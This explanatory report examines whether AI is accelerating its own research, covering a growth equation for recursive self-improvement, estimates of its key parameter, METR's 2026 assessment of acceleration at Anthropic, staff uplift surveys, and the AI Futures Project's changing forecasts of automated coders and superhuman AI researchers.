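A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly progress becomes harder as A rises.

When people do the research, A can grow at a steady rate only if L grows too. The right-hand side stays constant when λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Now suppose AI does all the research. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A gives

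growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β exceeds 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of 7%. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.1), a decrease of 7%.

These changes compound slowly. If the first doubling of A takes a year, ten doublings take 7.5 years when r is 1.2, 10 years when it is 1, and 13.9 years when it is 0.8. When r is 1.2, A becomes infinite in the equation after about 15 years. Physical limits would prevent this in any real system, but progress would be very fast well before the 15-year mark.

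When r is 0.8 in the equation, progress slows down even if AI does all the research. This is a counterexample to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. However, the equation includes only the extra copies that efficiency makes possible. If more capable AI researchers also have better ideas, L grows faster than A and the feedback is stronger.

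*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. Developers have to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help build the next one. If that takes six months, several rounds of improvement will take years, no matter how strong the feedback is.

### Estimates of r

On a steady growth path, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research inputs, so forecasters can estimate it without knowing λ or β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3x a year for algorithmic progress. It assumes that research inputs have also grown about 3x a year, since staff at leading companies has grown 2x to 3x and computing capacity about 3.3x. This makes r about ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, which is the boundary value.

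An estimate of r is therefore only as good as the estimate of algorithmic progress behind it. The paper lists several others, which would give these values if research inputs grew 3x a year:

| Algorithmic progress per year | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 |
| 2.5x | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 |
| 3x | Pretraining, Ho and colleagues | 1.00 |
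| 3.5x | All stages of training | 1.14 |
| 10x | All stages of training, Ho's best guess | 2.10 |

The small-scale figure applies if AI has to improve itself while training compute stays fixed. AI research would then run into diminishing returns quickly, unless it found new kinds of methods suited to fixed compute.

Research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has shown diminishing returns, with steady progress requiring ever more effort. Existing studies find the same for software and AI algorithms when AI does not contribute to the research. Even the highest value of r in the table is consistent with this, because r above 1 causes acceleration only once research labour grows as the algorithms improve.

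### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

AI doesn't yet do all AI research, so r alone can't show whether progress is already accelerating by itself. Cunningham and his co-authors define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Their condition multiplies r by two further quantities:

r × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1

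Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to an estimate based on Epoch AI's data. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, those 6.5 points also multiply research effort by roughly 2.7. When r is 1, this increase is just enough to keep the growth rate from falling.

To find the actual figure, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In a later Anthropic survey, staff reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, so 6.5 points would multiply research effort by only about 1.8. The economists conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

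Even 9% is probably too high. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it describes only human labour, which is one part of research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has a third of the influence on research output, quadrupling it multiplies research effort by 1.6, which works out to 3% per point.

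But an average over the whole period could hide a recent increase. If the first eight points had no effect and the last eight produced the entire fourfold gain, each of the last eight would account for a 19% gain, which is above the threshold.

Anyone who recalculates the 15% threshold with an estimate of algorithmic progress above 3x also has to lower the number of ECI points that each gain in efficiency is worth. Using Ho's 10x without that adjustment would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the feedback would appear to sustain itself already. But algorithms alone would then add 15 ECI points a year, more than the 14 that Epoch AI observes from algorithms and compute together.

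The Rosetta Stone paper provides different inputs for checking the threshold. In its data, better algorithms account for about 7.6 of the 14 points of frontier progress a year. If research inputs grow 3x a year, the threshold comes to 14.5%. The threshold is therefore better supported than the value of r, and the main uncertainty is how much each point affects research effort. METR (2026), where two of the economists work, calls the calibration "very loose" in a July 2026 note on the paper and says it can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

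All this holds compute fixed, but more capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more compute. The paper shows that the strengths of the two loops add, so together they can exceed the threshold even if the research loop alone doesn't. At 9% per ECI point, the research loop supplies 0.56 of the required total of 1. Each extra point would have to raise compute budgets by about 7% to supply the rest.

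AI companies' revenue has grown about 3x a year, or 8% for each point of capability. This comparison is generous, because all revenue growth is attributed to capability, while companies still pay for compute mostly with outside investment. Feedback loops that involve building data centres also take longer than software-only loops.

### The dispute over experiments

The research equation contains only labour, but researchers also need compute for experiments. If AI multiplies research labour but the number of chips stays the same, researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

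Suppose labour and experimental compute are equally important at first. AI then multiplies the labour by 100 while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 2x |
| 1 | 10x | none |
| 2 | 30x | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, AI labour can at most double research effort, and the feedback soon dies out whatever the original value of r. At an elasticity of 2, compute hardly limits research.

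Those who expect a bottleneck can point out that roughly nine-tenths of OpenAI's 2024 research compute didn't go into final training runs, and argue that companies would not spend so much on experiments if thinking could easily replace them. The compute needed for each useful test may also grow as frontier models get larger.

The case against a compute bottleneck is that companies chose their current mix of compute and labour when skilled labour was scarce and expensive. With abundant AI labour, they could design each experiment more carefully, stop failing ones sooner and concentrate on methods that small runs can test. Barnett estimates that many past innovations needed little compute, which gives this argument some support.

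Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to settle the dispute in 2025 by studying how companies' use of labour and compute changed with their relative prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result inconclusive. It proposes giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

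Research can also run out of easy improvements even when compute is plentiful. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low ones. METR tested how far agents get on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR used interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates to put the cost of human work at about $2,500 per 1% speedup.

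Six AI models then tried to improve an already highly optimised version, each with up to $10,000 for computing. They found some improvements cheaply, but spending beyond the first few thousand dollars achieved almost nothing. This supports the view that adding more agents brings rapidly diminishing returns. However, the contest is narrow, and METR published the test in July 2026, before that autumn's models came out.

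Cunningham and his co-authors also describe how uneven progress could produce a growth spurt that fades. If training involves two necessary processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, overall efficiency only doubles. Further progress then depends on the other process. AI might become excellent at optimising algorithms without improving as much at the broader work that would make it transformative. The date of an automated researcher would then move much more than the date of transformative AI.

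### How far feedback moves a date

As in the earlier worked example, physical compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency initially grows 3x a year. This time, AI research labour rises in proportion to efficiency from the start, so efficiency growth speeds up or slows down depending on r.

| Effective compute required | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times today's | 2.69 years | 2.55 years | 2.40 years |
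| 1,000,000 times today's | 5.6 years | 5.1 years | 4.4 years |

Whether feedback strengthens or fades changes the arrival of the nearer milestone by less than four months. The amount of labour AI adds when it takes over research matters more. If automation immediately multiplies research labour by ten, the thousandfold milestone arrives in 0.95 years with λ = 0.6 and 1.8 years with λ = 0.4. Progress accelerates sharply in both cases, although in the second r is below 1 and the acceleration would eventually fade.

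A forecaster interested in the next few years therefore needs to know how much research labour AI will add, when, and how much of it will be wasted for lack of compute. The value of r becomes important for milestones that are still distant after that first increase in labour.

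## Evidence from inside companies on whether AI is speeding up AI research

Outsiders can't easily judge how much research labour AI adds, because the tools, the people using them and most of the results are inside a few companies. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI had probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff say AI makes them about twelve times as productive. The staff figure measures uplift, which is how much more productive AI makes a worker or team, while METR's measures acceleration, which is the current pace of capability progress divided by its pace in an earlier period. The arrival date of transformative AI depends on acceleration, which may be small even when uplift is large.

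### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published it on 5 November. In a description quoted by Zvi, they say they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, the compute it uses in each area of training, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

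The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay replotted METR's chart and estimates the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

METR's estimate depends partly on models the public can't use. METR had scores for three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7x when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models.

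Based on all the evidence it saw, METR also thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x. Most of the staff on the project held this view, though they disagreed about some of the evidence.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic trains with more compute each year, but steady growth in compute should produce steady progress, as it did before. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the earlier pace, and everything else alone to 1.2 times.

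Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Other experts might have drawn different conclusions from that evidence, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

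Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, although it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

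METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. According to Zvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. After METR's assessment, some forecasters moved their dates earlier.

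The size of AI's contribution also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold at which AI lets the company make two years of research progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August, it said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold.

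METR's central estimate of AI's contribution is 1.8x, just below the threshold, but its range for the overall pace would allow a contribution of anywhere from about 1.2x to 2.6x. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra's own view, quoted by Zvi, is that Anthropic has passed the point its policy calls dramatic acceleration.

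### Why the estimate may be too high or too low

The AECI mostly covers tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less, and METR is more uncertain about it. METR also gives reasons to think that Anthropic improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration. If the normal rate was 20 AECI points a year instead of 15, the recent 29 points a year would be an acceleration of only 1.45x.

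Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, similarly argues that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with the frontier. Catching up can double one company's pace without making the best available AI improve any faster. Anthropic's acceleration brings transformative AI closer only to the extent that Anthropic leads the field, or that other companies speed up for the same reasons.

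METR may also have given too little weight to causes other than AI. According to dprkay, METR quotes eleven researchers, two of whom pointed to new staff as a cause. One ranked hiring first, and the other placed it in the top two. A third preferred an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted. But steady growth in staff, like steady growth in compute, would tend to maintain the old pace. Hiring could cause an acceleration if staff numbers began to grow faster or if the new recruits were unusually good.

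Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, leaving open how much AI contributed. This seems to conflict with METR's 80% figure, but not necessarily with its finding on compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but spending on staff, data or experiments may still have grown faster than before.

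*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, gives three reasons for a higher figure: some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, Anthropic may automate more of its research, and AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in the real-world effects of AI.

The 1.9x figure is an average since October 2025. Because a new model takes time to affect research, dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5x the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2x. If so, the average understates Anthropic's current pace, and extending it in a straight line would give forecast dates that are too late.

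METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments will soon cancel out the benefit of more AI labour. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so it has little confidence in this finding. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

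### Whether reasoning training explains the change

nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning training about a year after OpenAI requires no speed-up of research by AI. AI assistance can't easily explain OpenAI's faster progress in 2024, because the AI systems of that time were much less useful for research, so there is no need to invoke it for Anthropic's.

The two explanations imply different things about a company's records:

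| Evidence | Late gain from reasoning training | Research sped up by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for reinforcement learning | Rises sharply shortly before the change | Need not change |
| Efficiency of pretraining | Improves at the old rate | Improves faster |
| Pace after the change | Stays at the new rate or falls | Rises as models become more useful |
| Other companies | No second speed-up where the method is already in use | A speed-up wherever staff have similar tools |

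METR had access to the records needed for the first two tests, including compute for each area of training and the history of pretraining efficiency. Its published finding on compute doesn't settle the first test, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster, and Anthropic redacted the detailed breakdown.

Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Her argument works against causes whose effects soon run out. It is weaker against reasoning training, because Epoch AI found that reasoning models across the industry kept improving faster than other models after their initial jump. A year of faster progress at Anthropic is consistent with the same change happening there later.

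The timing also favours nostalgebraist's account of how the acceleration began. Developers would have built a model released in late 2025 with the AI tools available earlier that year, and METR's trial from the first half of 2025, described below, found that such tools slowed experienced programmers. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic also attributed the later jump in capability with its Mythos models to human work, though it didn't share details.

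Evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Its researchers use AI agents heavily, but its internal capabilities index has risen only slightly faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the industry. If agents had doubled the pace of research, the index should show a second large acceleration, and it doesn't. However, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026, which a one-time gain from reasoning training doesn't explain. Pachocki attributes part of this faster fall to automation.

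Both explanations could be correct, with reasoning training starting Anthropic's acceleration in 2025 and AI assistance keeping it going in 2026. METR's 80% figure is compatible with this sequence because it applies to October 2026. The public evidence can't show how quickly AI's share has grown.

Forecasters need to know what caused the faster pace because the cause affects how long it will last. If the benefits of reasoning training soon run out, the speed-up will bring distant milestones forward only slightly, like the temporary rise in slope discussed earlier. If AI is speeding up its own development and the feedback is getting stronger, those milestones could arrive in less than half the time the old pace implied.

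### How twelvefold uplift can produce twofold acceleration

The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls. According to The Indian Express, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had estimated half that. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual productivity isn't the same as company productivity.

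METR has reason to distrust such answers. In a 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues at METR gave 16 experienced developers 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, reports that the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

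That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR found it increasingly hard to repeat the experiment with newer ones. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of developers in a later trial withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most with these tasks, so METR considered its new speed-up estimate a likely lower bound. The trial probably also missed the developers who used AI most heavily.

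Researchers can also work faster without producing proportionally more value. Someone who can make ten charts in the time that one used to take is ten times as fast at making charts, but the extra nine may add little. METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value in its own survey of AI users, published in May. It considers surveys cheap and useful but flawed, mainly because respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

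In another May publication, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing, and overly coarse questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had focused on full automation of research and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before then. Much of the effect on forecast dates might therefore come before full automation.

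Code output can be measured without relying on self-reports. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure in a July note for METR, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. The models imply that coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

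In a simple model, writing eight times as much code raises research output less than eightfold. Coding has a share s of the influence on a researcher's output, and thinking, reading and planning have the rest. If only the amount of code changes, output rises by a factor of 8^s, which is 2x when s is a third and 2.8x when s is a half. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises by 1.6x and 2x respectively. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and no one else checked his mathematics.

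A company's pace of progress rises by less than its researchers' output because progress also depends on compute. The earlier discussion of research costs assumed that labour has a third of the influence on research effort and compute for experiments has the rest. Under that assumption, the twelvefold figure, if accurate, would multiply research effort by 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. The overall pace would rise by less than that even if algorithmic progress rose in proportion to research effort, because algorithms account for only slightly more than half of frontier progress in the Rosetta Stone data.

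| Uplift of each worker | Increase in research effort | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 6x | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| 8x | 2.0x | 1.5x |
| 12x | 2.3x | 1.7x |

A true 12x uplift would thus give an acceleration of about 1.7x, close to the 1.8x due to AI in METR's figures. The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their true uplift would be 8x and the acceleration about 1.5x. The polls suggest that uplift doubled from 6x to 12x within a few months, which would raise the overall pace by less than 20%.

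These figures rest on rough assumptions, so their agreement with METR's estimate shows only that the two claims can both be true. The acceleration would be smaller if researchers duplicated each other's work, or if extra labour were a worse substitute for experiments than the table assumes. Staff also used a different baseline from METR. They compared working with AI to working without it, while METR compared Anthropic's pace with a period when staff were already using some AI. The effect on Anthropic's models will also be delayed, because research done with the October model will mostly affect later releases.

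### Anthropic's measure of automated research

Uplift estimates treat AI as an assistant, but Anthropic also tries to measure how much of the work AI directs. In September 2026, it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges research could affect both the work and the measurement.

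Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the data in a comment that Zvi quotes. He expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks that research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But the two published percentages allow a wide range of dates. If February's figure was 1%, a straight line reaches 50% in February 2027 and 90% late that year. An S-shaped curve, which rises fastest in the middle, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027. The last part of the work may be the hardest to automate, in which case both curves give dates that are too early.

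A rising share doesn't translate directly into faster progress. Suppose the 26% is a share of the time the work would take people, AI now does its part instantly, and people do the other 74% no faster than before. The research would then take 74% as long, a speedup of 1.35x. AI would have to lead half of all research to double the pace this way. The actual effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people spend much of the saved time checking Claude's work.

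Anthropic's staff told METR in interviews that AI still speeds up research mainly by helping people, though with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. According to McCandlish, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training without people. Forecasters therefore can't infer from Claude leading 26% of the work that it produces 26% of the important ideas.

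OpenAI's spending shows how heavily its researchers now rely on agents. According to dprkay, a researcher at the 90th percentile of use was spending $7,500 a day on AI by mid-August, twice as much as in early July. dprkay assumes that this figure is based on public prices and that OpenAI's real costs are about a tenth of it. At that rate, the researcher's AI use would cost OpenAI about $190,000 over 250 working days, and three more doublings would bring the cost to $1.5 million. Companies can't keep speeding up research by doubling their spending every five weeks, though cheaper models might let them continue for longer.

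### Success on everyday research tasks

Data on individual tasks inside OpenAI and Google suggests that AI is much less capable than benchmark scores imply. In September, OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates on research tasks of different lengths for January through July, and extended the series in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam's 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google come from these figures.

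The OpenAI figure is already generous, because Naam raised it to allow for faulty tools and for tasks too ambiguous for anyone to complete. For comparison, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at about four hours in early 2026. Horizons predicted from newer models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

If these gaps stayed constant, a given capability would reach everyday work about five doublings late, or about 20 months at four months per doubling. But Naam finds that the length of tasks AI could reliably complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict, so the gap is widening. Forecasters who apply benchmark trends to real research would then predict dates that are too early, and the error would grow the further ahead they looked.

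Part of the gap exists because experts who know a project work much faster than the people METR times. If these experts were ten times as fast, the remaining gap would be about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. The rest may come from unclear instructions, unfamiliar tools and results that are difficult to check. METR's older tests mostly leave these out, but they are normal parts of research, so a forecast of automated research has to account for them.

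Slow growth in reliable task length is harder to explain away, although the mix of tasks may have changed. As agents improve, researchers are likely to give them more difficult work, including tasks of the same length that they wouldn't have delegated before. The success rate could then stay flat even as the agents got better. OpenAI could test this by running its newest agents on a fixed sample of tasks that researchers assigned in January.

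Agents that are reliable only on short tasks can also speed up research, because a person can check their work and redo what fails. OpenAI's agents succeeded at about 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Suppose a researcher delegates four-hour tasks to agents with that success rate, spends 20 minutes checking each result, and redoes the failed tasks from the beginning. The researcher's average time per task falls from four hours to about two hours and 56 minutes, a 1.36x speed-up.

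The same agent couldn't run a research programme without supervision. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row and the agent has an independent 35% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete the project about once in 36,000 attempts. With an 80% chance at each task, it would complete the project about once in nine attempts. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against early dates for fully automated research than against METR's estimate that AI-assisted research is already moving faster.

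## How one forecasting group's dates moved from 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes its model of AI progress and its reasons for most changes to its forecasts, so outsiders can trace what moved each date. During 2025 its members moved their dates later, and during 2026 they moved them earlier. The largest delay and the largest advance both came from the part of the forecast that covers how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do that research alone.

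### The three stages of the December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model simulates the leading AI company many times, with different parameter values each time. The AI Futures Project took some of these values from data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The group extends METR's time-horizon trend and guesses the horizon an Automated Coder would need. It then adjusts the trend down for slower growth in compute and staff, and up for AI's help with research. It also assumes that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon.

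Replacing that last assumption with plain exponential growth, while keeping Kokotajlo's other settings, delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months moves the exponential version's date up to 2030. The required horizon is also very uncertain. Kokotajlo put it at three years of work and Lifland at about 125 years, a difference of more than five doublings.

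In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a physicist objected to the idea of an infinite horizon. The physicist argued that a programmer might do ten years of actual coding in a career, so an AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would already be superhuman, and that chess programs beat every human without being able to solve infinitely long puzzles. Kokotajlo replied that if an AI gains more from each extra hour of work than a person does, the person never catches up, however long the task. But he agreed that an exponential trend with a lower required horizon was also reasonable, and users can choose it in the model.

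In the second stage, AI automates what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model multiplies taste by the number of experiments to get research effort, then uses an equation like the one discussed earlier to convert effort into algorithmic efficiency. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher. The length of the stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when the stage begins, and how fast that taste improves.

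The third stage is a feedback loop in which AI does all the research and improves itself. The outcome depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With median settings and only taste improving, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster instead.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later one takes 20% longer, ten doublings take 13 years. If each takes 30% less time, as in the group's April 2025 model, ten take about 19 months. Progress in the full simulations is faster than this because they also include growing compute and better coding. Lifland still thought it was too slow, because the simulations leave out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. He raised his estimate of the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within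 three years from 43% to 60%.

### The revisions

The group became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its milestone then was the Superhuman Coder, which is somewhat harder to reach than the Automated Coder. The group also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's members now use "AGI" to mean TED-AI.

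| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman Coder | 2030 | Models gave 2027 and 2028, and he allowed for unknown errors |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | late 2029 | New model |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2032 | New model, plus allowances for errors and scarce data |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | Faster time-horizon growth and a lower required horizon |
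| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2030 | Faster time-horizon growth |
| August 2026 | Both | Automated Coder | slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | Same model |
| November 2026 | Whole team | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | 2028 | Doubts about his earlier date of 2027 |
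| April 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | 2031 | One year after his Superhuman Coder date |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | December 2030 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*, and the new model |
| January 2026 | Lifland | TED-AI | January 2035 | New model |
| April 2026 | Both | TED-AI | about 1.5 years earlier | Same as for the Automated Coder |

Several newspapers reported the December forecasts as a retreat from 2027. Lifland explains in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that some newspapers compared the year the group had thought most likely with a new median. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its median falls after its most likely year, so this comparison produces an apparent delay even if nobody has changed their mind. Some newspapers also attributed results from Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's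 own median for AGI moved by less than three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

Both men's forecasts had moved much further before 2025. Kokotajlo's median for AGI fell from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, though Lifland inferred the 2070 figure from a single probability. Lifland's own median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. It then rose to 2035 by November, partly because of corrections to the group's model.

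One critic, a physicist who writes as titotal, said that model had neither a strong conceptual justification nor validation against existing data. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project answered that it had never asked people to trust the model completely and that it used other evidence too. titotal's criticism persuaded the group to drop one of its arguments for faster-than-exponential growth.

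### What caused the changes

The December model gave the Superhuman Coder a date of December 2031 with Lifland's median settings. The comparable version of the April model gave January 2027. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Cause | Kind of change | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizons grew more slowly than expected | New data | 0.6 years |
| Other estimates, mostly about time-horizon growth | Parameters | 0.4 years |
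| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | Parameters | 1 year |
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | Model structure | 2 years |
| Limited compute for experiments | Model structure | 1 year |

The last two rows, which concern algorithmic progress, account for three of the five years. Slower staff growth also slows algorithmic progress, because there are fewer researchers to find improvements. New data accounts for only slightly more than half a year.

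Much of the two-year delay comes from correcting a mistake in the April model, which left out diminishing returns to research. In that model, if AI permanently doubled research output, algorithmic efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the research equation with r equal to 1, permanently doubling research inputs eventually leaves efficiency only twice as high as it would otherwise have been. If efficiency grows 3x a year, that is a lead of about seven and a half months. The April model also overstated the effect of early AI systems on research. About half of the overstatement came from a bug, and the rest from a choice about how the effect grows between today's AI and a Superhuman Coder.

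AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April 2026 change to METR's revised tasks, results for new models, a shorter doubling time and Kokotajlo's lower required horizon. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's cut brings his date forward by 15 months over ten doublings. He also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, which brings the date forward by about another six months at the new rate. Lifland's date moved about as far without a lower required horizon.

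None of the four causes is a new estimate of algorithmic progress. Time horizons combine the effects of compute and better methods, so a faster trend in time horizons lowers the effective compute the model requires for an Automated Coder, regardless of which of the two caused the faster trend.

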